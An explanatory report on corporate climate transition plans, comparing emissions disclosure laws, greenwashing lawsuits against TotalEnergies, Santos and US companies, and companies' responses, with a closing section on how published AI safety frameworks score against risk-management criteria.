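Managers seem to have used the published data to compare their plants with their competitors', which Tomar calls benchmarking. If Marlow learned that a rival's furnace emitted 1.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel while its own emitted 1.8, its engineers would have good reason to look for waste. Differences in emissions within industries narrowed by 20% to 31% after publication. How a facility compared with its peers also predicted how much it would cut, but only when the comparison used figures that were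 public at the time. Companies that often looked up their competitors' financial filings made larger cuts.

Tomar considered other explanations for the cuts. Offshoring is unlikely to account for them because they were concentrated in industries such as cement, where production is hard to move abroad. Cheap shale gas is a more serious possibility, because gas emits less carbon dioxide than oil or coal and US output was growing quickly. Tomar adjusted for regional gas prices, which reduces the problem but may not eliminate it.

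There was no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. The effect was larger for facilities in states whose senators favoured climate action, which suggests companies were worried about future legislation. If so, the same rule might achieve less when legislation looks unlikely.

An 8% reduction would take Marlow's direct emissions from 9 million tonnes to about 8.3 million. That is a good result for a reporting rule, but Marlow has promised to halve its emissions, and tuning its furnaces to match a rival's would not be enough.

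### A French law that asked for plans

France's Grenelle II law of 2010 requires companies with more than 500 employees to publish an emissions report with a list of planned actions, and to update it every few years. In *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure*, Bourveau, Garel and Romec (2024) studied 2,124 privately owned companies covered by the law. They left out listed companies, which face pressure from investors to report anyway.

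Only 1,137 of the companies, about 53%, filed any reports between 2014 and 2021, although most should have filed at least two. Companies in carbon-intensive industries were less likely to file.

Almost all the companies that filed set a target and listed some actions, but about three-quarters of the Scope 1 action plans contained no numbers. Only 17% of companies gave a time horizon, 9% mentioned a scientific method for setting targets and 2% mentioned an external audit. Combining the filing rate with the share of plans that had numbers implies that only about 13% of the companies covered by the law produced a Scope 1 plan with any figures.

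Weak enforcement probably explains much of this. France had no fine for failing to report until the end of 2015, and the €1,500 fine it then introduced was probably less than the cost of preparing a report. The maximum fine rose to €10,000 in 2019 and €50,000 in 2023, doubled for repeat offenders. Bourveau and colleagues found no sign that the regulator or the courts were actively enforcing the requirement. The reports also appeared on a government agency website that few people visit, and the rules gave companies little guidance on estimating emissions.

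The US program shows that a reporting rule can work without many penalties. Facilities certified their own reports, and when Tomar was writing, the EPA had never taken enforcement action over them. But the EPA ran electronic checks on each report, queried odd figures and could impose fines of up to $37,500 a day. It also told companies how to measure their emissions, so their competitors could understand the results.

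French companies that expected larger emissions cuts tended to achieve larger cuts, especially when their plans included numbers. Bourveau and colleagues could test this only for the few companies that filed at least twice, and these were probably the most committed. The result suggests that a plan with numbers is a better sign of intent than one without, but it doesn't show that the law caused any of the cuts.

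### What the first EU reports contained

The EU's reporting directive is a much stronger test of compulsory disclosure because it sets detailed standards and requires an outside auditor to check the reports. The first reports covered 2024. EFRAG, the body that drafts the standards, used a language model to read them and checked samples by hand. *State of Play 2025* found that 55% of 656 companies said they had a transition plan, and *State of Play 2026* found that the share had risen to 69% of 905 companies.

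Among the 554 companies in both samples, the share with a plan also rose by 14 percentage points, so the increase was not caused by the second sample having more companies from Sweden and Norway. Having to state publicly that they had no plan may have prompted some companies to write one. Others may have been working on one already, and EFRAG had no comparison group outside the directive.

These shares are far higher than CDP's 32%, but the first companies to report under the directive were large and mostly European, which may explain much of the gap.

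The plans' contents were less impressive than the headline figures. EFRAG observed in 2025 that only a few companies fully explained the components of their plans. In a hand-checked group of 50 companies, about 70% described their near-term Scope 1 and 2 targets as compatible with 1.5°C, and only around 40% of those extended the target to Scope 3. In 2026, 57% of companies said both their near-term and long-term targets were compatible with 1.5°C, but EFRAG counted these declarations without comparing the targets with an emissions pathway, which TPI does.

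*Research sheds light onto companies' first year sustainability disclosures*, by the public-interest law organisation Frank Bold, found similar results for 100 large European companies. It found that 54% outlined a transition plan and 73% reported targets for cutting emissions. The directive had clearly changed what companies disclosed, since 94% described their impacts on people and the environment, up from 15% in a similar sample a year earlier. But only 15 of 56 companies explained what might prevent their climate plans from succeeding, such as their dependence on carbon-intensive assets or a change in technology or regulation.

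Outsiders also need to know how much a company will spend and how much its existing equipment will emit over the rest of its life, which assessors call locked-in emissions. If Marlow relines a furnace that emits 4.5 million tonnes a year and runs it for another fifteen years, it locks in 67.5 million tonnes. EFRAG's reviews don't report how many plans disclose spending or locked-in emissions, but smaller reviews suggest that plans are weak on both. One review of ten plans from companies in France's CAC 40 share index, described by EUbusiness, called for more numbers on both.

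Sustainable Fitch's *Beyond net zero* examined about 40 companies in electricity, oil and gas, cement, steel and mining. It found that 26% of them either allocated less than 1% of their total spending to the transition or gave too little detail to work out their spending on it. Not all of these companies reported under EU law, so this figure is only a rough guide to what the directive produces.

EFRAG included only reports that an outside party had checked, so its figures can't show how common assurance was. These checks are still a large improvement on the French plans, hardly any of which mentioned an audit. But they are less useful for judging a plan, because an auditor can confirm that Marlow's board approved €3 billion for a hydrogen furnace without assessing whether that is enough. The CAC 40 review called for auditors to do more to point out inconsistencies within plans.

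National regulators have also begun to check the reports. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) reviewed their first year of enforcement and found that most companies met the requirements satisfactorily, though several areas needed improvement. Some companies' transition plans did not match what they reported under the EU Taxonomy, the official list of activities that count as green. BDO's *ESMA publishes report on 2025 Corporate reporting enforcement and regulatory activities* adds that regulators frequently found weaknesses in climate disclosures and in their links to the financial accounts.

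The consequences were mild. According to Hogan Lovells' *ESMA publishes 2025 report on EU corporate reporting enforcement and regulatory activities*, regulators took action against 15 companies in a sample chosen partly for risk, telling them to correct the problem in future reports. Another 19 examinations were still open. Requiring a later correction is a reasonable response to an honest mistake in a new system, but it would not deter a company that wanted to mislead.

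### Banks before and after the law applied

Finance Watch studied 64 large banks that hold about 75% of the EU banking sector's assets. Of those that published a report under the directive, 86% had emissions targets but only 59% disclosed a transition plan. Some plans were aligned with warming of more than 2°C, and it was unclear whether the law allowed this. Finance Watch argued that the law should allow such plans if the bank disclosed how far they fell short of the Paris Agreement, because readers learn more from a weak plan than from a target alone. If the law does allow them, the directive could make plans more complete without making them more adequate.

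Several governments were late in writing the directive into national law, which allows a rough comparison. In Finance Watch's list, 22 of the 39 banks (56%) in countries where the directive was already law disclosed a full plan, compared with 13 of 25 (52%) in the other countries. The legal duty therefore seems to have made little difference in its first year. But the banks in the second group expected the law to cover them soon, and most had already prepared a report, so the prospect of a duty may have affected them almost as much as the duty itself. Five of the six banks that published no report were in Germany, where some businesses had lobbied hard against the standards.

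*International practices in climate transition plan reporting* (2025), a paper published for the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, made a wider comparison between regions, covering 72 of the world's largest financial companies and 78 large industrial companies in sectors such as mining, oil and gas, and food. It judged transition plans against two voluntary frameworks and found that companies based in the EU or the UK were significantly more likely to produce a credible one.

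The law may not have caused this, because the paper looked at rules only up to the end of 2024, before the first EU reports came out. Investors, governments and public opinion in Europe may have encouraged companies to write plans without any legal duty. The UK had published detailed recommendations through its Transition Plan Taskforce, but companies did not have to follow them, and none of the country's large pension funds produced a plan that complied with them.

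The paper also found signs of greenhushing among financial companies, or saying less about climate goals or actions to avoid criticism or legal risk. This is easy when reporting is voluntary, because a bank can leave its plan off its website. A duty to disclose makes silence harder but may encourage companies to promise less. Jiang and colleagues found that more 2020 targets disappeared in countries with compulsory environmental disclosure, which is consistent with this concern.

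### How the EU dropped the duty to adopt a plan

The CSDDD would have gone further than any of these rules by requiring large companies to adopt a transition plan and carry it out. In November 2025, Finance Watch reported that the compromise texts under negotiation still included the requirement, though some of the wording was much weaker. In December, negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to remove it, so it never applied to any company.

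Even the original duty would automatically have treated a company that disclosed a plan under the reporting directive as having adopted one. Finance Watch warned that a company could therefore satisfy the law with a plan that fell short of the Paris Agreement.

EU lawmakers also narrowed the duty to report. *Europe's sustainability reporting rules are working*, from the German government climate programme EUKI, said that the thresholds under debate would exempt nearly 90% of companies, leaving only those with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. Sustainable Fitch notes that banks still have a separate duty under EU banking rules, which have required them since January 2026 to have plans for managing the financial risks of the transition. That is a different aim from cutting the emissions they finance.

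Long-running mandates are also at risk. In 2025 the EPA proposed a rule to reconsider the US reporting program that Tomar studied, and EDGI (2025), a group that monitors public environmental data, objected that the EPA's justification was insufficient and arbitrary. France, by contrast, has kept its law since 2010 and raised the fines. Laws that demand more seem to meet more opposition, and a company that expects lawmakers to repeal a requirement has good reason to delay expensive compliance work.

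### Standard text or usable numbers

Critics of compulsory reporting expect it to produce boilerplate, and some of the EU reports support them. EFRAG found that 81% of the companies that considered supplier relationships important enough to report on said they used environmental and social criteria to choose suppliers. Most of them relied on asking suppliers to sign a code of conduct, and only a minority described doing anything about suppliers that performed badly. Marlow's lawyers could write that kind of disclosure once and reuse it every year.

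Supporters reply that outsiders can use compulsory figures even when the companies publishing them would rather they didn't. A draft of *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* found that when the UK rule took effect, share prices rose for companies that disclosed low emissions for their industry and fell for those that disclosed high ones. Sustainable Fitch cites a 2025 survey in which 86 of 100 UK-based institutional investors called transition plans useful for their decisions, although a survey answer doesn't commit them to using the plans.

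The two sides largely describe different kinds of disclosure. The UK and US rules that reduced emissions required figures in tonnes, which competitors or investors could compare directly. Most of a transition plan is prose, and Sustainable Fitch advises investors to read plans as narratives that they cannot compare directly, with the possible exception of targets and capital spending. Finance Watch found that some banks gave their targets only in running text, and asked EFRAG to require a table.

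Compulsory plans therefore won't necessarily cut emissions by 8%, as compulsory emissions figures did. They could have a similar effect if the law made every steelmaker state, in the same units, how many tonnes each action would save, what it would cost and when it would happen. Marlow's managers and shareholders could then see that a rival was converting its furnace three years earlier for the same money.

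Nobody has yet shown that a duty to disclose a plan reduces emissions. Only two years of EU reports exist, and Australia's compulsory climate reporting began in 2025, according to Climateworks, a research centre there. The EU's decision to exempt smaller companies may help researchers test the effect, because they will be able to compare companies just large enough to report with slightly smaller ones that no longer have to.

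## Legal action over misleading climate plans

A company may break the law by misleading people about a voluntary climate target, though usually not by missing it. Campaigners, consumers and public authorities in several countries have sued companies for misleading claims about their targets. Assessors mostly have to rely on what companies publish, but a company that is sued may have to hand over internal emails and have its managers explain where the numbers came from. However, the court rules only on the challenged statements, which may be a few sentences in a long plan.

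### How a plan becomes a legal claim

Most of these cases use general laws against misleading consumers or investors. Suppose Marlow Steel promises "a clear path to net zero by 2050" on its website. A customer who paid extra because of that promise might ask for the difference back, and a shareholder might claim for losses on the shares. A campaign group will more often ask the court to order Marlow to withdraw the statement. The claimant has to show that they have the right to sue and that the statement was likely to mislead its intended readers.

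Nobody can prove today that a promise about 2050 is false, so Australian courts ask whether the company had reasonable grounds for the promise when it made it. Markovic (2026) explains this test in *Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility v Santos Limited*, a Federal Court judgment on the gas producer Santos. The court asks whether the facts the company knew at the time would have given a reasonable person a basis for the statement. Sincere belief is not enough. The company must also produce evidence of its grounds, or the court must presume that it had none.

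Suppose that by 2025 Marlow had an engineering study, price quotes from hydrogen suppliers and a budget. Its promise of a hydrogen furnace by 2032 would then have had reasonable grounds, and would not have been misleading even if hydrogen later cost twice as much as expected. If its managers had instead picked 2032 because it sounded good, the promise would have been misleading even if hydrogen turned out to be cheap and the furnace opened on time.

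This is close to the distinction between greenwashing and honest failure. It also means that the court does not judge whether the company delivered on its plan. Later events matter only if they help show how likely the plan was to work when the company announced it.

A careful planning process helps a company's defence but isn't decisive, because a statement can be sound or baseless regardless of how carefully the team worked. A company can also mislead by leaving out something readers would reasonably expect it to mention.

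### TotalEnergies and Santos

Two judgments show that whether a court finds a climate claim misleading depends heavily on who the claim's readers are. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2025) ruled on the oil and gas company TotalEnergies on 23 October 2025, and Markovic ruled on Santos on 17 February 2026. Some accounts date the Santos ruling to 23 February, when she published her reasons.

| | TotalEnergies | Santos |
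|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Greenpeace France, Friends of the Earth France and Notre Affaire à Tous | Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a campaign group that owns Santos shares |
| Main statements | An "ambition" to be carbon neutral by 2050 and "a major player in the energy transition" | A "clear and credible" plan to cut Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 26–30% by 2030 and to net zero by 2040 |
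| Audience | Household energy customers | Investors, banks and financial advisers |
| Result | Three of 44 communications misleading | All claims dismissed |
| Orders | Withdraw one message, publicise the ruling, pay €8,000 to each group and €15,000 towards their legal costs | ACCR to pay Santos's costs |

### What TotalEnergies' customers understood

The company had changed its name from Total in May 2021 and advertised its new strategy widely. The three groups sued the following March. The Paris court first had to decide which of the 44 communications counted as advertising, because the relevant EU law covers messages directly connected with selling to consumers but not material such as annual reports for investors.

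That removed most of the case. Of the 30 communications about carbon neutrality and the energy transition, 18 did not contain the words the groups had complained about, nine were company news, and three appeared on the website where TotalEnergies sells gas and electricity to households. One of those three was on a page that gave "5 good reasons" to choose the company and invited readers to subscribe by phone. The other 14 communications, on fossil gas and biofuels, either lacked the disputed claims or had no direct link to a sale, so the court did not decide whether the company's claims about those fuels were accurate.

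TotalEnergies argued that an "ambition" is a hope, not a commitment, but the judges held that consumers would see no difference between "ambition" and "commitment". The company also argued that no single path to carbon neutrality exists, and that the Paris Agreement binds governments, not companies. But the court found that the company had clearly echoed the agreement's global goal when it wrote about facing "the challenge of climate change" and reaching carbon neutrality "together with society". In 2021 the International Energy Agency had published a scenario for reaching that goal with no investment in new oil and gas fields beyond those already committed.

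TotalEnergies was following its own scenario, in which it kept investing in oil and gas. The three messages were misleading because the company had not told its customers this. The court said expressly that it was not its job to assess whether the scenario was sound, and it did not find the 2050 plan unrealistic. TotalEnergies might have won if it had stated beside its ambition that it intended to keep expanding oil and gas.

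The law also requires that the messages affected what people bought, and the ruling is less convincing on this point. TotalEnergies had submitted a survey in which price was the deciding factor for French energy customers. The court answered that customers increasingly consider the environment as well, but gave no figures.

The remedies were modest. The court refused the groups' request for a compulsory warning on the company's future climate advertising that fossil fuels are the dominant cause of climate change. Two of the three messages were already gone from the website, so the company had to withdraw only one passage, with a penalty of €10,000 for each day of delay. It also had to pay the groups a total of €39,000 and post a notice of the decision on its consumer home page for 180 days. It did not have to post the notice while an appeal was possible, but it has since posted the Tribunal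 judiciaire de Paris orders on that site.

Lawyers have described the outcome accurately but with very different emphases. *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025), by the company's law firm, Jones Day, stresses how many claims failed, while Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025) stresses that no court had previously found an oil major liable for misleading the public about its climate plans.

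### What Santos's investors understood

ACCR challenged an investor presentation from December 2020 and two reports from February 2021. It asked the court to declare that Santos had broken the law and to issue an injunction, but did not seek damages.

The two sides disagreed about how much Santos's readers knew. ACCR pointed out that about 80% of shareholders held fewer than 5,000 shares, and argued that many would be fairly unsophisticated. Santos wanted the court to imagine a single, well-informed investor. Markovic accepted that there were several kinds of reader, and did not assume that they had scientific training or had read all three documents. But she held that they would know an oil and gas company can meet a long-term goal in various ways, and would expect its plans to change.

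A reader of that kind would take "realistic" to mean that Santos could achieve the plan, not that it would. The company's chart of its route to net zero used words such as "potential" and paler colours for later years. Its chief executive had also told investors that hydrogen still needed a market and trillions of dollars of infrastructure. Santos therefore needed evidence only that it could achieve the plan.

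ACCR also attacked the assumptions behind the plan. Santos assumed that its emissions would stay at 5.9 million tonnes a year from 2025 to 2040, while it produced the equivalent of 120 million barrels of oil a year. Internal data showed about the same emissions in 2030 for only 103 million barrels. At that rate, emissions from 120 million barrels would be a million tonnes higher:

5.9 × 120 ÷ 103 ≈ 6.9 million tonnes

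According to ACCR, Santos set its figure almost overnight in August 2020 on the instructions of its chief executive, who did not give evidence. Santos replied that it could choose to develop gas fields containing less carbon dioxide. The judge found that the internal data modelled the company's options, that senior managers were free to decide differently, and that the targets came from several years of work.

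Both sides relied on evidence from David Collis, a professor of strategy. He said that long-term climate targets have to rest on uncertain assumptions about technology, prices and regulation, which supported Santos. He also said that a thorough strategy review takes at least four or five months and needs documented, quantified analysis, which supported ACCR. Markovic decided that a reasonable reader would not have thought Santos had done detailed economic or market analysis of a range of future scenarios.

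This is probably the most questionable part of the judgment. Investors who ask how many tonnes of emissions each action will save, as TPI does for large funds, could well expect a company to do some analysis before calling a plan credible.

The finding on hydrogen is also hard to reconcile with how a reader without scientific training would understand the term. Santos had promised "zero-emissions" hydrogen made from natural gas, with equipment to capture the carbon dioxide. Experts on both sides agreed that the equipment captures most, but not all, of the carbon dioxide. Markovic held that the industry used the term loosely and that readers would have understood it to include capture and offsets. The industry expert whose evidence she preferred admitted that he had found no publication using "zero emissions hydrogen" in that sense. But he remembered people in the industry using it that way,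 and a 2021 article co-written by an expert on the other side reported that many governments treated "zero-emission" and "low-emission" hydrogen as equivalent.

ACCR also complained that after 2030 the plan included no further cuts to Santos's own emissions and relied entirely on carbon credits. Markovic answered that no reasonable investor would read "net zero" as zero emissions, and that the 2021 climate report had mentioned offsets. But the report's passage on offsets covered the period to 2030, and ACCR's complaint was about the following decade.

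Williamson (2026), in *ACCR appeals Federal Court's Santos decision*, reported on 18 March 2026 that ACCR had appealed. ACCR says the judgment sets a standard for climate commitments "well below market and investor expectations" and leaves investors to find the underlying assumptions themselves. *Santos greenwashing case*, an article in the university magazine Monash Lens, predicts that courts will demand more of companies over time. *ACCR v Santos*, by Turnbull, Button and colleagues (2026) for the law firm Allens, draws lessons from the case for compulsory climate reports, so the appeal could affect many companies besides Santos.

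The two judgments can be reconciled. TotalEnergies addressed households without telling them about its plans for oil and gas, while Santos told investors that its emissions would rise until 2025 and that its route to net zero depended on new markets. If Marlow put the same sentence in an advertisement and in its annual report, the Paris court would consider only the advertisement.

Neither court decided whether a plan was adequate, so Santos's win does not show that its plan was in line with a 1.5°C pathway. Santos's 2040 target covered only Scope 1 and 2 emissions. According to ACCR, Santos's operations emitted 7.74 million tonnes in 2019–20, while customers burning its gas emitted 28.6 million, so the target left out nearly four-fifths of the total. Santos had a separate Scope 3 target for 2030.

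### Pledges in US courts

The United States has no single test for climate pledges, and most cases depend on state consumer law. *Carbon Reduction Commitments and Greenwashing Liability in the United States* (Husselbee, 2026), a Harvard Law School paper, summarises 11 cases. Most have not got past a motion to dismiss, the company's request that the court throw the case out before anyone gathers evidence.

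| What the case was about | Cases | Survived | Partly survived | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A product, with no future commitment | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| The whole company, including a future commitment | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The pattern is surprising because a claim about a product on sale today should be easier to test than a promise for 2050. Who sued may partly explain it. Consumers brought all five product cases, and they have to show that the company caused them specific harm, for example by charging more for a supposedly green product. A case against the online marketplace Etsy failed because the customers had not shown that the same goods were cheaper elsewhere. States have more freedom to sue on behalf of their residents. A state and two campaign groups brought three of the four cases that survived.

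Companies also won product cases by explaining their claims. A court held that a reasonable shopper who read the whole label on Evian water would not take "carbon neutral" as a promise of zero emissions. The shoe company Allbirds had published its method for calculating its products' carbon footprint, and a court treated a customer's complaint as a criticism of that method. A court dismissed a case over Apple's "carbon-neutral" watch because a general claim that carbon offsets are unreliable was not enough, though that ruling is under appeal. Specific criticism can get further. A court let a case against Delta Air Lines continue after a customer gave detailed reasons why the airline's own offsets were flawed.

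Eleven cases chosen to illustrate the law are too few to estimate how often such claims succeed. The four cases that survived a motion to dismiss were only allowed to proceed, and none has yet ended in a finding that the company misled anyone.

US courts commonly dismiss very general statements as "puffery", meaning promotional talk that no reasonable person would rely on. Walmart printed on a seafood product that it was "on a path to becoming a regenerative company". A federal court in Illinois called this "corporate blather" and dismissed that part of the case, but let customers keep challenging the more specific claim "100% Sustainably Sourced".

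When a company pledges to meet a goal by a set date, a court may ask whether it ever intended to do what was needed. This approach comes from a case about Coca-Cola's recycling goals, in which an appeal court in Washington, DC, distinguished a company that tries and fails from one that never meant to try. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, then went to court over the meat company Tyson Foods' pledge to reach net zero by 2050. In February 2025 the court hearing that case refused to dismiss it, because Tyson was doing so little of what it had promised. The court added that Tyson might have misled consumers by not telling them that current technology could not achieve the goal.

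A test of intention is easier for companies to pass than the Australian test, which requires reasonable grounds. If Marlow's board sincerely meant to build a hydrogen furnace but had never studied the idea, the company could pass a test of intention without having reasonable grounds for its plan.

Tyson settled in November 2025. It had to remove its claims about cutting emissions from its websites, and for five years it may not repeat them or make new ones unless an expert acceptable to both sides verifies them. That month, New York's attorney general also settled a case with the US arm of the meat company JBS over its promise of net zero by 2040. JBS agreed to pay $1.1 million and to describe net zero as a goal or ambition instead of a pledge, although the Paris court had just held that consumers see no difference between an ambition and a commitment.

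The wording of local law has been important in two cases against Exxon Mobil. New York City accused Exxon, BP and Shell of advertising themselves as environmental leaders while investing little in clean energy. A court dismissed that part of the case because the city's law covers only statements connected with the sale of consumer goods, much as in Paris. The city has appealed. Massachusetts forbids deception in any trade or commerce, and its courts have let a similar case against Exxon proceed. The judge noted that a technically accurate half-truth can still break the law. That reasoning might apply to a company that calls itself net zero but leaves out Scope 3 emissions, though Husselbee says the courts have not settled this question.

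Investors who sue for securities fraud have a harder task than ACCR, which lost even though it did not have to prove any intention to mislead. The investors must show that the false statement was important, that the company made it knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on it and that it cost them money.

### The EU's new rule on green claims

EU Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, goes further than any of these tests. A company that advertises its future environmental performance to consumers must have a public plan to support the claim. The plan must be detailed and realistic, with clear, objective and verifiable commitments and measurable targets, dates and resources. An independent expert must check it regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. PwC Legal's *Paris Court issues landmark greenwashing ruling against TotalEnergies* (2025) notes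 that the Paris judges interpreted the older law in light of this directive almost a year before it applied.

Suppose Marlow started selling garden tools under the slogan "net zero by 2050". Its planned actions and its €3 billion all fall before 2035, so it has no detailed plan for the last 15 years. Its auditor confirms how much Marlow emitted but does not check the plan. Marlow's advertising would be much easier to defend if it used the 2035 target and the company hired an expert to review its progress on the furnace.

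The rule links an advertisement to all three tests of credibility, but it is weakest on adequacy. It requires a fairly complete plan, and regular expert checks should reveal problems with delivery. But a plan can be detailed and realistic and still be far too small. A company that advertised such a plan as in line with the Paris Agreement could still lose a case like the one against TotalEnergies.

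The directive also would not cover what Marlow tells its shareholders or the manufacturers that buy nearly all its steel. A company can avoid having to produce a plan by not advertising its goals. The EU has no general duty to adopt a transition plan, so a company's own advertising is now one of the few things that can make a detailed plan compulsory there.

### How companies have responded

Canada gives the clearest example of companies ceasing to talk publicly about their climate plans. In June 2024 it changed its Competition Act so that a company claiming environmental benefits for its business had to prove that it had adequate evidence, based on an internationally recognised method. Penalties could reach 3% of the company's worldwide revenue. The Pathways Alliance, a group of the six largest oil-sands producers, immediately removed almost everything from its website and social media,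 including material on its plan to reach net zero by 2050. It blamed uncertainty about what the new law required.

In its November 2025 budget, the Canadian government said its greenwashing rules were having the opposite of the desired effect because some companies were slowing or reversing their environmental efforts. It planned to drop the rules' reference to an international method and to stop outside groups from taking greenwashing cases directly to the competition tribunal. Companies would still need adequate evidence for their claims.

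The emptied website does not show whether the Canadian alliance had good evidence for what it removed. If it had none, the public lost some misleading advertising and the law worked. If it had the evidence but feared an expensive argument about methods, the public lost useful information. The alliance's members could have resolved the doubt by publishing the evidence, but "internationally recognised" was a vague standard and the penalties were large, so their caution was not necessarily an admission that they lacked it.

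Other companies still make climate claims but have softened their wording. TotalEnergies told the Paris court that it had deleted most of the disputed messages from its websites after the groups sued. In the US, companies have a legal reason to be vague, since courts tend to dismiss general statements as puffery and to examine specific ones. A cautious lawyer might advise Marlow to replace "we will open a hydrogen furnace in 2032" with "we are on a journey to cleaner steel". That change would make its plan worse by every assessor's standard and more like the vague commitments that Bingler and colleagues linked to faster growth in total emissions after 2017.

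Softer wording does not always protect a company. Husselbee warns that if a company heavily qualifies its claims in investor documents but advertises confidently to consumers, those consumers can use the qualifications as evidence that the advertising overstated how certain the company was. A company whose lawyers compare the two will probably tone down the advertising.

Greenhushing also has causes unrelated to greenwashing law. In 2024, Texas and nine other states sued the investment companies BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, arguing that their membership of climate alliances restricted competition. BlackRock and many others then left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, which suspended its tracking of members' progress. Vanguard settled in February 2026. These companies faced legal risk for appearing to do too much about the climate, so their silence is weak evidence of the effect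 of laws against exaggeration.

### Does enforcement improve plans or only claims?

Most of the visible effects of legal action so far have been on companies' claims. The court ordered TotalEnergies to remove one passage, but not to change its investments. In its defence, the company forecast that its total energy production, including electricity, would grow by 4% a year until 2030, and said that new oil projects were necessary. JBS changed one noun in its climate claim. The Canadian oil-sands companies took down web pages, which does not change their emissions.

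Accurate claims still matter because other people base decisions on them. Internal documents in the Santos case include a message from BW Offshore, which was raising money for a production vessel at one of Santos's gas projects. BW Offshore had approached about 20 international lenders, and several had asked about the project's long-term carbon footprint, so it wanted to know how Santos planned to reduce the footprint. Such lenders need to distinguish a funded plan from one that is only an aspiration. If a court punishes baseless plans, companies with sound ones may find it easier to raise money.

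Enforcement could also improve plans by leading companies to check them before announcing them. Under the Australian test, Marlow's lawyers would want to see the engineering study and the hydrogen quotes before they approved the promise. Managers may learn from the study that the furnace is cheaper than they thought, or that the date is impossible. The EU directive should have the same effect on companies that advertise to consumers, but the judgments and settlements do not show whether such preparation lowers emissions.

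The main argument against strict enforcement is that it may discourage companies from setting targets, and targets can influence a company's behaviour even when its plan is incomplete. In June 2021, six months after announcing its targets, Santos changed its internal risk policy to allow "no tolerance" for decisions that would cause it to miss them. A Santos executive told the court that the 2040 target was meant to motivate the business. This evidence comes from a company defending itself, and the policy change does not show that emissions fell. However, the World Benchmarking Alliance also found that companies with ambitious targets tended to cut their emissions more.

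So far, fear of lawsuits does not seem to have led many companies to abandon their targets. In Net Zero Tracker's data, the status of targets changed little between 2025 and 2026, despite the judgments and settlements of that period. Targets have weakened among the largest companies, but this has other likely causes, including politics and cost. Companies seem more willing to change their advertising than their formal goals, which suggests that a well-designed rule could remove unsupported claims without leading many companies to drop their targets.

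Companies' incentives depend a good deal on how the legal restriction is designed. The Canadian law combined large penalties with an unclear standard of proof, so the safest course for companies was to say nothing. Tyson's settlement sets a clear condition for making claims again, which is that the company must satisfy an agreed expert. If Tyson thinks shoppers will pay more for meat from a company that can prove it has cut emissions, it has a commercial reason to gather that evidence before the restriction ends in late 2030.

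## How AI companies' risk plans score so far

Assessors have far less evidence on AI risk plans than on climate plans. Companies began publishing AI risk plans in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies that have agreed to publish a plan had done so by December 2025. With so few plans, one company's rewrite can shift the average score, and nobody has yet been able to track a plan for as long as researchers tracked the 2020 climate targets.

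### Twelve plans against the standards of older industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all 12 plans. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each plan from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than loose ones such as "we may consider".

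Suppose an AI developer promises not to release any model that lets a biology novice complete more than half the steps in making a dangerous virus, unless its filters block 99% of requests for that help. An outsider with the test results could check whether the developer kept this promise. If the developer instead promises "appropriate safeguards" for models that give "meaningful uplift", outsiders can't tell when the promise takes effect or what it requires.

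Most real plans are closer to Fennick's vaguer version. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for danger, and none scored above 10% on numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's plan has one of the few numerical thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. It is met when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts several months. If a generation took ten months in 2024 (an invented figure), the required pace would be one every two months.

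Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These are weighted averages that give partial credit, so they avoid the problem with CDP's all-or-nothing rule. No company reached 50% in any of the four areas.

A plan that combined the best score any company earned on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median, using only provisions that some AI developer has already published. Companies can fairly object that the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational, but the comparison with other AI companies is harder to dismiss.

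The gap between typical and best practice is widest in governance, where the combined plan would score 75% and the median is 20%. Companies can appoint a senior executive responsible for risk without a scientific breakthrough, yet the median score for having one was 0%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. Such measures are cheap compared with a hydrogen furnace, but managers lose some freedom, because a risk officer with real authority can delay a launch.

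Every company also scored 10% or less for having a process to find risks that nobody has yet identified. The median score was 6% for measures to keep a model under control if it does not behave as intended. No company promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of each plan, so a careful company that writes little may score below a careless one that writes well. They also checked whether a plan made a commitment, not how good the commitment was. Fennick would get credit for a clear threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI also helped write the plan of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were generous.

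### Nothing like a 1.5°C pathway

These scores mostly measure completeness. AI has no agreed equivalent of a climate pathway for judging adequacy. The closest thing a company could offer is a risk tolerance, which states the combination of severity and probability it will accept. Fennick might say that it will accept no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year that its models contribute to an incident that kills 1,000 people. The public could then argue about whether that limit is too high, and experts about whether Fennick's safeguards meet it.

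No company has published a tolerance in that form. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's plan refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's to thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their damage figures differ by a factor of more than 100, and neither company says what probability of such harm it would tolerate. Without stating that probability, a company can hardly show that its safeguards are sufficient. Half of the companies scored 10% or less for justifying that their thresholds and safeguards keep risk acceptable.

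Under some plans, companies also measure risk against what competitors are doing. If a rival already sells a model that gives the same help with a virus, Fennick could argue that its own release adds little danger and that it can relax its safeguards. An oil company could make the same argument about a field that someone else would otherwise develop. The argument may be correct each time a company makes it, but if every developer reasons this way, they can all end up with weaker safeguards than any would have chosen alone. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans contained such a clause when Stelling and colleagues graded them.

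### Grades since the first law took effect

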